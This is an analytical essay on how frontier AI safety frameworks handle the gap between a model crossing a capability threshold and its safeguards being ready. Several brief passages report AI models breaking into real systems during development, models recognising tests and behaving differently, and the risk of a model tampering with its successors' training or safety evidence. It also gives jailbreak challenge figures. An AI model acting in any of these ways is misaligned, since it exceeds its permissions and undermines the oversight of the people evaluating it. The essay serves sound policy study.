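# What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise when a capability threshold is crossed before safeguards are ready

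## What gap do these provisions cover?

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy on which dangerous abilities it watches for in its models and what protections it will apply to each. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve such policies, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The companies write their own frameworks and can change them, and Anthropic (2026) calls its own voluntary. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, that the frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE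 Act and the EU AI Act.

All three companies follow a conditional rule that if a model reaches a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability, certain safeguards must be in place. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) sets one threshold at models that could significantly help a person with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic calls the safeguards for this threshold ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). They include classifiers (separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers), access controls, an ongoing search for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its restrictions) and security measures against theft. OpenAI grades dangerous abilities as High or Critical. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and a model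 reaches the one for cyber attacks when it gives attackers enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale".

The word "must" leaves open what Y has to come before. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for a High model before deployment, and for a Critical model during development as well. The promise in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), since replaced, covered both training and deployment.

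Suppose a model crosses a capability threshold on 1 March, the developer's tests reveal this on 1 May, and the safeguards start working on 1 September. The interim period, from the crossing until the safeguards work, lasts six months. Nobody knows it has begun for the first two months, so an interim provision, meaning any text on what the developer does during this period, can guide the developer only in the last four.

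### How the gap opens

Developers test their models' abilities at intervals. Anthropic at first allowed three months between rounds of testing. In October 2024 it switched to testing after six months of accumulated improvements or a fourfold rise in effective compute, which combines computing power with gains in algorithmic efficiency. It made the change because the three-month schedule had pushed its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. Under the *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), Google does a full assessment before a model's first external deployment, and repeats it for later versions if their abilities have risen enough to undermine the earlier judgement. Abilities can rise between assessments even without a large new training run, which OpenAI gave as a reason for automating more of its tests in 2025.

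The usual remedy is to leave a margin below the threshold. Google sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels to flag when a model may reach one before the next full assessment. Anthropic's first policy had a numerical margin, a sixfold scale-up between the tested model and the threshold. The company dropped the number in 2024 because it considered the science of evaluation too immature to predict the right buffer with confidence. Anthropic conceded on its policy page that it had relied on observation and rough predictions in one domain, but it saw minimal risk in this while abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. That reasoning does not cover a sudden jump, because a margin protects only against a rise smaller than itself and nobody knows how large a jump to allow for.

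Tests can also miss an ability that the model already has, because drawing it out takes work. On the same page, Anthropic says that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Google warns that outsiders may put significantly more effort into drawing out abilities than its own assessors do, except in AI research, where it expects nobody to try harder than it does. Anthropic's current policy also acknowledges that models may learn to recognise a test and behave differently in it.

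A case from 2026 illustrates the delay. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on extensive non-public data and concerned Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. This was not a firm finding, but if METR is right, the models had crossed the threshold almost four months before it published its judgement.

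Even the start of the interim period can be open to interpretation. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, then an unreleased model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as a preliminary assessment, with the formal classification still to come. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. The weeks in between belong to the interim period only if "cannot rule out" counts as crossing the threshold.

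*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had published a system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, saying that its newest model had probably not met the same threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since only the system card concerns a single model. An interim period can therefore begin before the model that justifies it exists.

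A company can also have a motive to declare a crossing late. Williams and Freund relay Anthropic's own argument that its older policy created a perverse incentive not to declare a crossing, because doing so would bring costly safeguards or even a pause.

The safeguards then have to be built, which can take months even when a design exists. In October 2024 Anthropic had planned four layers of ASL-3 protections against misuse, from access controls to a rapid response to new jailbreaks, but was still developing them. It first activated ASL-3 seven months later, in May 2025. Safeguards that are harder to build may not be possible yet. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, thinks Security Level 5 on the research organisation RAND's scale for protecting models is not currently possible.

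Some safeguards have never been specified. Anthropic referred for years to ASL-4 standards, the next level up, but Williams and Freund say it never clearly defined them. In March 2025 it also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time its models reached the one below. Google writes that the specific mitigations for models beyond the current frontier "may be determined" once a model reaches the level in question. Waiting makes some sense, because a list of controls written in 2023 for the models of 2026 would have been largely guesswork. But a company can't build safeguards before it specifies them, so unless design work starts before a model crosses the threshold, such a framework makes an interim period close to certain.

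### What the developer may be doing in the meantime

After a model crosses a capability threshold but before the safeguards are ready, its developer might keep training it, use it internally, give a few outsiders access, or release it to everyone, and the dangers differ for each.

Further training can widen the gap by making the model more capable while its safeguards stay the same. A model can also do harm while it is still in development. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic later discovered its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations.

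In internal deployment, the developer's own staff and systems use the model, often to help develop the next one. There are no malicious customers in this setting, so the main worry is how the model itself behaves. Anthropic gives the example of an AI system that has the opportunity to manipulate how its successors are trained, or to tamper with the evidence people use to judge those successors' safety.

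In a limited external deployment, only a small group of vetted testers or customers can use the model. Google did this with Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026, when it withheld the model from the public "for now", according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Limited deployment is less risky than a public launch, and some access of this sort may be necessary to end the interim period, because outside evaluators need to use the model to test its safeguards. OpenAI planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations evaluate Astra's cyber abilities before deployment. General release then opens the model to anyone, including people who look for jailbreaks full time.

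Not all the companies use this division. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has headings for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The finer division is useful because a developer can truthfully say it is withholding a release while training and internal use continue at full speed.

### Why theft matters before release

A model can be stolen even if the developer withholds it from customers. Anyone who copies the trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, can run it elsewhere without the developer's classifiers and account checks, and can retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests. The developer can't cut off a thief's access to the copy as it could by closing a customer's account. The security part of Y therefore has to be ready as soon as the dangerous weights exist, which may be long before any launch, whereas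 protection against misuse by customers can wait until there are customers.

How much theft matters depends on the threshold. For models that help with biological weapons, Google recommends fairly modest security, reasoning that the groups with most to gain from such a model are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal it. It recommends much stronger security for models that could automate AI research, since a thief could use one to build a more powerful model. Anthropic argued in May 2025 that a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on all kinds of requests, was likelier than theft to give many people access to an unguarded model. Google's argument about biological weapons and Anthropic's about jailbreaks are not unreasonable, but both also justify cheaper security.

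### Four ways to draft for the gap

The strictest provision requires a company to halt further work if safeguards are not ready. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's original policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready before the next level. Outsiders can check a halt fairly easily, at least where it applies to release. But a company that admits to crossing a threshold must then stop work, which gives it an incentive to keep quiet.

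A policy can instead let work continue under a temporary substitute that provides the same protection. Versions 2.0 to 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed this and called the substitutes interim measures. A company whose classifier is not ready might, for instance, restrict the model to vetted customers and have staff read the logs. The protection then depends on who judges whether the substitute is equivalent, which is hard to judge when the original safeguard has no specification to compare it with.

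A third option is to leave the decision to named people. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether plans for development and deployment are adequate. This approach handles unforeseen situations best, but outsiders can hold the company to little more than having the right people make the decision.

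Finally, the drafter may say nothing, which leaves readers to interpret the general rule. Read strictly, "Y must be in place" requires a halt, because it has no exception. The rule can also be read as leaving management free to decide what to do when Y is not in place, and a company with a rival close behind will find that reading attractive. A single framework can also combine these approaches, for example with a halt on release, discretion over training and no provision for internal use.

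### Competitor clauses and amendments

An interim provision applies when a safeguard is late, while a competitor clause lets a company go without a safeguard because a rival does. OpenAI, for example, reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, on conditions that include a public acknowledgement. Anthropic's first policy had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", which its second version widened to cover cases where any developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. An interim provision lapses when the safeguards are ready, but a competitor clause can apply for as long as the rival goes without them, and the company may never add the missing safeguard.

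An amendment can close a gap by changing the threshold or the required safeguards, without anyone building anything. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers. The March edition had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under state control. One reason Anthropic gave was that few employees would be capable of stealing a model. Amendments do not always close a gap. Anthropic revised its threshold for AI research in July 2026, after internal discussion of unclear cases, and declared the revised threshold met four months later.

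### The editions compared

These frameworks change often, so the comparison depends on which editions are used. Google DeepMind replaced version 3.0 with version 3.1 in April 2026, according to the history on its page *The Frontier Safety Framework*. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability*, found that 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, assesses critical levels separately from the lower "tracked" levels that 3.1 introduced. OpenAI has been rewriting its framework since August 2026, when Axios reported the plan, and no successor is known. The comparison includes Anthropic's version 2.2 because it is the last edition with interim measures.

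| Framework | Edition | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Replaced by version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Latest known edition |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2 | 15 April 2025 | Latest known edition; under revision since August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Latest known edition; replaced version 3.0 of 22 September 2025 |

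## What did Anthropic mean by reducing interim risk to acceptable levels?

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause scaling or delay new deployments whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures for the next level. Scaling meant any broad increase in a model's capabilities, whether from more computing power or better algorithms. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced the pause with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until the safeguards were ready. Anthropic's changelog lists no change to this clause in versions 2.1 and 2.2, and the company dropped it in February 2026.

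### The pause in version 1.0

The first policy divided safeguards into containment measures, mostly security against theft, and deployment measures against misuse. Anthropic had to have the containment measures before it trained a model at the new level. It needed the deployment measures only before anyone used the model, inside the company or outside, so it could train the model without them.

Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. It would test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and it left a sixfold margin between the warning level and the level of real concern. Suppose real concern begins at 60 units of effective compute, so the warning level is 10. A model that passes at 9 units is next tested at 36, where it sets off the warning but is still well below 60. Anthropic could then pause while the model was not yet dangerous, and if the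 margin was right, the interim period would never begin.

If a warning came and the containment measures existed, Anthropic would activate them and carry on. If they didn't, it would pause training and analyse the model. If it concluded that the test had been too cautious, it would write new tests and update the policy, with the board's approval, before resuming. If the model was close to the next level, Anthropic would not resume until it had defined that level and put the containment measures in place. If the model had already passed the level during training, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights. Senior staff, including the chief executive and the head of information security, would then decide whether the danger justified deleting them.

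The first policy, version 1.0, was less strict than the word "pause" suggests. It let Anthropic keep serving existing customers under temporary safeguards, but only for models it had underestimated before release. Anthropic would stop offering such a model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. In an emergency, it would quickly add the minimum safeguards needed to continue service. It expected that it would rarely need to withdraw a model, because of the sixfold margin.

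Anthropic also committed to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. Version 2.2 has procedures and exercises for pausing training, but nothing about money. A company that has promised investors or customers a new model by a certain date will find it harder to pause, whatever its policy requires.

### When the later clause applied

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the interim clause applied "in any scenario" where the company determined that a model required ASL-3 safeguards and could not implement them immediately. The clause could apply even when Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, because the company had to act as though it had unless it could show that the model was well below the threshold.

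The clause covered only ASL-3, however. The same policy had two higher thresholds, one for substantial help to a state's weapons programme and one for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic expected both to require ASL-4 protections, and it promised to describe those protections before it trained or deployed a model that reached either threshold. If a model had unexpectedly reached one, no interim provision would have applied, only the general promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards.

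It is also unclear whether Anthropic could have used the clause to launch a new model. The text refers to "de-deploying" and "re-deploying", which suggests a model already public when Anthropic discovered the problem. But "any scenario" is broad enough to include a model awaiting release. On that reading, Anthropic could have launched a model above the threshold with substitutes for the full safeguards, although another part of the policy made deployment conditional on the full set. Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive and try to clarify the text in the next edition.

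### Interim measures

Once the clause applied, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures. These had to "provide the same level of assurance" as the relevant ASL-3 standard but be faster or simpler to implement. This requirement is stricter than requiring Anthropic to do its best, because a measure that removes only half of the excess risk does not qualify.

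For deployment, Anthropic's examples were blocking the model's responses, switching to a less capable model in a particular domain, and making automated monitoring more sensitive. Blocking and switching are crude, but they can plausibly protect as well as the unfinished safeguards would. A company whose biology classifier isn't ready could refuse every question about viruses, or send those questions to an older model that is well below the threshold. Either measure would deny attackers a useful tool, though students and vaccine researchers would lose it too. More sensitive monitoring is a weaker example. It produces more alerts, but those that come after the model has answered can't undo the answer, so the value of monitoring depends on how quickly staff can act and how much help an attacker needs.

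A footnote committed Anthropic to choose, among the measures that met the safety criteria, the one that disrupted customers least. This did not formally weaken the standard, but in practice it would have pushed the company towards the subtler measures, whose equivalence is hardest to judge.

For security, Anthropic's example was to keep the weights in a single-purpose, isolated network that met the ASL-3 standard. A popular product would be hard to run from such a network, so this measure would probably mean taking a commercial model offline.

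### Withdrawal, deletion and training

If interim measures could not adequately reduce the risk, Anthropic committed to withdrawing the model and replacing it with one below the capability threshold. It could bring the model back once the model met the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. If the failure was in security, Anthropic committed to "delete model weights". This is stricter than version 1.0, which only required executives to consider deletion.

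Anthropic called this an unlikely event and thought that stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary". That is believable for deletion, since a company that can move the weights to an isolated network doesn't need to destroy them. But the people deciding whether interim measures were good enough would know that the alternative was to lose a product, or a model that had been very expensive to train. That would give them an incentive to judge the interim measures sufficient, and a harsher last resort would strengthen it.

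The clause's firmest rule was on further training. While a model lacked the ASL-3 Security Standard it required, Anthropic would not train another model of comparable or greater capability. It would track the new model's abilities and compare them with the existing model's during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Once the new model had used as much effective compute as the old one, Anthropic had to pause training until it had implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard and established that this was sufficient for the new model.

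At least as Anthropic wrote the rule, interim measures did not lift this pause. Keeping the old weights on an isolated network might be acceptable, but Anthropic could not train a more capable model until it met the full security standard. It did not have to meet the deployment standard as well, so training could continue even if the classifiers against misuse were not ready.

### No deadline for "promptly"

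The clause did not specify a number of days or limit how long interim measures could stand in for the required safeguards. They could last "until the ASL-3 Required Safeguards are in place", and Anthropic made no provision for the full standard proving too hard to meet. This would do little harm if the interim measures really were equivalent, but if they were slightly worse, nothing in the clause would have forced the company to replace them with the required safeguards.

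Anthropic had been more precise elsewhere about how quickly it would act. In version 1.0 it promised to fix newly discovered vulnerabilities promptly, for example within half the time it would realistically take for catastrophic harm to occur. Version 2.2 required the company to fix jailbreaks promptly enough that they did not meaningfully increase an attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe. Both standards tie the speed of the fix to how long the harm takes to develop, and Anthropic could have used either in the interim clause.

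Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks, if not months, to make serious progress towards a biological weapon. If the true figure were eight weeks, a yardstick of half that time would have given Anthropic four weeks to act. The company thought it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days of discovering a jailbreak, but that entirely new defences might take weeks to months. Four weeks would have been ample time to repair an existing safeguard but very little to build a new one, which may be why a drafter would leave out such a limit. The assumption about attackers is also uncertain. Anthropic admitted that a novice might obtain a useful plan in a short session and carry it out later without the model, in which case even four weeks would be too long.

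### No number for "acceptable"

Anthropic did not define acceptable risk directly. It said the safeguards required at each threshold were intended to reduce risk to acceptable levels, and that it had weighed the risks and benefits of developing frontier models when it drew them up. Acceptable risk is therefore roughly the risk that remains once the ASL-3 safeguards are working. This makes the clause consistent with the requirement of equal assurance, but leaves unspecified how large the remaining risk is and over what period it should be measured.

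The period matters a good deal. Suppose, using invented figures, that a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per year is acceptable. A model crosses the threshold 90 days before its safeguards are ready, and during that time the risk is 1% a year, ten times the acceptable rate. Those 90 days add a risk of 1% × 90/365, or about 0.25%. Whether this is acceptable depends on what kind of limit the 0.1% is.

| What the limit means | Result in the example | Does the gap pass? |
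|---|---|---|
| The rate may never exceed 0.1% a year | 1% a year throughout the gap | No, it fails from the first day |
| The total may not exceed 0.1% in one year | About 0.32%, counting the rest of the year at the normal rate | No, the gap uses up the whole allowance by day 37 |
| The total may not exceed 1% over ten years | About 1.22% if the normal rate applies after the gap | Only if the later rate falls to about 0.08% a year |

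An acceptable level of risk could be a long-run total or a rate. A limit on the total would let a company accept a dangerous quarter and promise to make up for it afterwards, but a limit on the rate would not. The phrase "acceptable levels" fits a rate more naturally, though "act promptly to reduce" implies that the rate will be too high for a while. If Anthropic had chosen a total, dividing it by the yearly risk would have given a deadline. At a risk of 1% a year, an allowance of 0.1% would run out in about 36 days.

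Anthropic did once put a number on acceptable risk, but it measured how much a model improved people's weapons plans, not interim risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average. Those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, which Anthropic reported as an improvement of 2.53 times. In its threat analysis, Anthropic set the limit for acceptable risk at 2.8 times and expected significant additional risk at five times or more.

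These figures help determine whether a model needs ASL-3 protection, but not whether a temporary measure is good enough for a model that does, because the trial tested the model without safeguards. They are also imprecise, as Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points either side of both averages. If people without the model would really have scored 12%, a score of 63% with it would be more than a fivefold improvement, but if they would have scored 38%, it would be less than 1.7-fold.

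Anthropic wrote that it could not quantify the danger of AI-assisted weapons from solid real-world statistics, so it read its own deployment standard qualitatively. The company had to identify the most likely routes to harm and place significant obstacles in them. It acknowledged that others might read the standard more strictly, as requiring safeguards that cover every route or are 100% effective, and rejected this as disproportionate. I think it was right that demanding perfect protection is unreasonable. But "the same level of assurance" can be no more precise than the standard it refers to, so under this reading an interim measure would also pass if it placed significant obstacles in the most likely routes.

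### Equivalence as a constraint

The clause still matters, because equal assurance removes most of the danger from an interim period if someone enforces it. In the example above, suppose that Anthropic blocks all the dangerous topics after five days, which brings the risk back to the acceptable rate for the remaining 85. The total risk over the 90 days is then about 0.04% instead of 0.25%, compared with about 0.025% if the safeguards had been ready from the start. Customers would notice the blocking, but the delay in building the proper safeguards would have reduced safety only slightly.

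A substitute could also be compared with the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which had seven criteria, including red-teaming (having people attack the system to find weaknesses), monitoring and quick repair. Anthropic had described a similar substitution for trusted users, who could have a version of the model with reduced safeguards if vetting, access controls, monitoring and incident plans gave equivalent assurance.

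Some parts of the comparison could rest on measurements. In a public challenge on earlier classifiers, 339 people got past the defences on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got past them on all eight, after an estimated average of 50 hours of work. A company could run the same challenge against an interim measure to see whether it held up as long. The result would still need careful interpretation, because Anthropic warned that the classifiers it deployed were smaller than those in the challenge and might be less robust.

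Enforcement is the weak point. Version 2.2 provided for an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers would check only whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, not whether the outcome was safe. They might confirm that the right executives had approved an interim measure without assessing whether it was equivalent to ASL-3.

Looking back in 2026, Anthropic said the policy had given it an incentive to build better classifiers, and judged that ASL-3 had proved feasible overall. This is evidence that a required standard can get safeguards built in time, but it doesn't show how Anthropic would have behaved if the safeguards had been late.

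### Lowering the standard because of a rival

A footnote in version 2.2 let Anthropic change what counted as equivalent. If a rival without equivalent safeguards posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the total risk would then be small. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

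This makes some sense, because a terrorist group needs only one unguarded model, so a second adds less danger than the first. But every company can reason the same way about the others. Anthropic had ruled out this reasoning in Version 1.0, where it measured a model's risk against a world without other advanced AI systems, expressly to avoid a "race to the bottom". It wrote that danger from other companies' language models did not make danger from its own acceptable.

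The footnote also affects the interim clause. Interim measures had to match the ASL-3 standard, which was Anthropic's working definition of acceptable risk. Once the company lowered the required safeguards, weaker interim measures would match them, and the interim period might end without any new protection.

### The launch of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic came closest to needing the clause in May 2025, when it first activated ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4. It had begun preparing earlier. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but progress suggested that a later model would soon be near it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company decided to protect its next top model whether or not it had to, so that it would be ready early and could start learning from experience.

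The evidence on Opus 4 was mixed. In the planning trial it stayed under the 2.8 limit, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. The model scored 0.83 on one of two long virology tasks, above Anthropic's 80% threshold for counting a model as dangerous, and 0.72 on the other, in the range that called for more evaluation. Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte noted substantially increased risk at certain stages of acquiring a weapon. But Opus 4 outperformed experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, short of the 27 that would have caused concern, and every participant in the planning trial made critical errors.

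Anthropic called the activation precautionary and provisional because it had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It might remove the protections if further testing cleared the model. The label describes the evidence accurately but makes the step sound more voluntary than it was. Anthropic chose to prepare early, but once the tests proved inconclusive, its policy required ASL-3. By the company's own account, a model needed the higher standard unless the company had determined that it was sufficiently far below the threshold.

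At launch, classifiers checked prompts and answers in real time, and slower, more powerful ones looked for jailbreaks afterwards. Anthropic paid outsiders up to $26,000 for finding a universal jailbreak, and it had manually vetted some users for exemptions. It also reported more than 100 new security controls. For example, anyone who wanted access to the weights needed a second person's authorisation each time, and the access expired automatically.

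Some of these measures were still unfinished. The real-time classifiers covered only biological weapons at first, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Limits on outgoing data, which rely on model weights being very large files that are slow to copy out, were "preliminary". Anthropic expected them to become tight enough over time that a thief would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before someone noticed. It was also still reducing the number of exceptions and bypasses to its controls, and predicted that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect".

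About a week before the launch, version 2.2 had narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defined as those with standing access to systems that process model weights or the ability to request temporary access. The standard thus no longer covered theft by the employees best placed to commit it. It still covered basic insiders, who had no standing access and could not request temporary access.

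Anthropic defended the change partly by saying that, for its threshold on AI research, it was more worried about sabotage by the model than about theft. The two-person rule on access also offers some protection against a dishonest employee, whatever the standard requires. The timing is still awkward, because if Anthropic could not have met the March version of the standard on launch day, it would have needed interim measures, and after the amendment it did not need them. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic could have met the March version. The company listed better protection against more sophisticated insiders among its future improvements.

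Anthropic did not invoke the interim clause. It presented the full ASL-3 standard as implemented, for both deployment and security, and argued in its safeguards report that its measures met the standard. Because Anthropic treated the preliminary controls as early versions of permanent safeguards, nobody had to decide whether a substitute gave the same assurance as the standard. A critic might still call those controls interim measures.

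In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that the company had released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without meeting its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 first. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that Anthropic had a defined process for changing it. The company later pointed out that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely answered that the original promise had also included detailed tests for warning signs. Anthropic ran some tests for ASL-4 abilities on Opus 4, including red-teaming by experts, and was confident that the model fell well short. But it described its work on those threats as preliminary, and the 2023 policy would have required it to finish defining ASL-4 before training a model like Opus 4.

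A similar situation arose in February 2026, in the last weeks of version 2.2. A model reached the policy's lower threshold for AI research if it could fully do the job of a junior, remote-only Anthropic researcher. It then needed ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February. As with ASL-3, the company prepared a safeguard before it had declared the threshold crossed. It had little alternative if it wanted to avoid a gap, because the clause offered no interim substitute for a missing written case.

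## What does Anthropic's current policy say instead?

Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, and has amended it four times since, most recently in July. None of the new versions has a general rule for the period between crossing a threshold and having safeguards ready, like the old promise to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels. Anthropic now promises fewer safeguards, treats the rest as public goals or recommendations to the whole industry, and commits to explaining its decisions to go ahead. A few passages still apply to this period. Their first real test came in November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI research.

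### Two columns of safeguards

Version 3.4 centers on a table of four capability thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for new ones. Another covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily that the systems could sabotage important work, and the last covers automated research. For each threshold, one column lists Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to achieve whatever its rivals do. The next lists what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations unilaterally.

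The two columns are nearly the same for known weapons, because Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet the industry standard as well. They differ for new weapons. A model reaches the new-weapons threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to design such a weapon. Anthropic plans to apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers on detecting the most likely threats early. It recommends that developers across the industry have a strong argument that even well-funded attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about Level 4 on RAND's scale, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by states.

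Suppose a new model crosses the threshold for new weapons, and Anthropic's security would stop a criminal gang but not a foreign intelligence service. Under version 2.2, the general promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards would have applied. Under version 3.4, Anthropic extends its classifiers to the new topics, reports that it falls short of the industry recommendation, and may continue if it thinks the benefits justify the risk. It has no deadline for closing the security gap, because it never promised security that would stop a foreign intelligence service.

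On sabotage, Anthropic plans to publish a description of what its models can do and tend to do, how it monitors them, and how large it thinks the risk is. For the industry as a whole, it again recommends a strong argument, this time that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic expects to be able to make that argument but does not guarantee that it will.

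### The roadmap and the Risk Reports

Anthropic sets out its goals for better safeguards in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The company describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments. It promises to grade its progress openly and says it will try not to lower a goal just because it can't reach it. It hopes the roadmap will be a "forcing function" that gets difficult safety work done despite commercial pressure.

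Anthropic used the same phrase for what it had valued in the old policy. In its announcement of version 3.0, it says the old rules pushed staff to treat safeguards as requirements for training and launching new models. The pressure came from the risk that missing safeguards would stop a launch. Under the current policy, if Anthropic misses a roadmap goal, it has to admit this publicly but can still launch the model.

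The second new instrument is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. For each threat, the company assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards, whether it has crossed the relevant threshold, and whether it meets the industry recommendation. It then explains whether the benefits justify the risks. A large enough benefit can now justify a high risk, whereas version 2.2 required safeguards to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

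Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If the company justifies going ahead partly by citing its rivals, its report must compare their safeguards with its own and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The report also needs more approval than usual if the comparison plays a major role in the decision.

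Risk Reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, including any it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Williams and Freund think this is a meaningful improvement, since a model can be dangerous before release, and they knew of no other leading company that explained its internal deployment decisions in a structured way.

### What still works as an interim provision

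The commitments in Appendix A, which depend on what competitors do, come closest to the old pause. Two of them can require a delay, but only for "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed the AI research threshold, so crossing only a weapons threshold doesn't trigger them.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
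| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model, when Anthropic has one or is about to | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such models, or about to have them, can make strong safety arguments | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
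| Strong evidence that one has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A competitor is close behind, and its safeguards are weak or unknown | Nothing in Appendix A | No |

The last row is missing from Anthropic's own list, although it describes the situation a company in a race is most likely to face. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies, and says it will then use its best judgement. But both promises to delay require good evidence about other companies' unreleased models or safeguards, so if the evidence is poor, the text gives Anthropic more reason to continue than to stop.

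Version 3.1, in April 2026, added that Anthropic may pause development or deployment even where Appendix A does not require it, and that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. The company could already do this, and it described the change as mostly a clarification. The addition does not oblige anyone to agree to a pause, but it may help an employee who wants one, because nobody can now argue that Appendix A lists the only permissible reasons.

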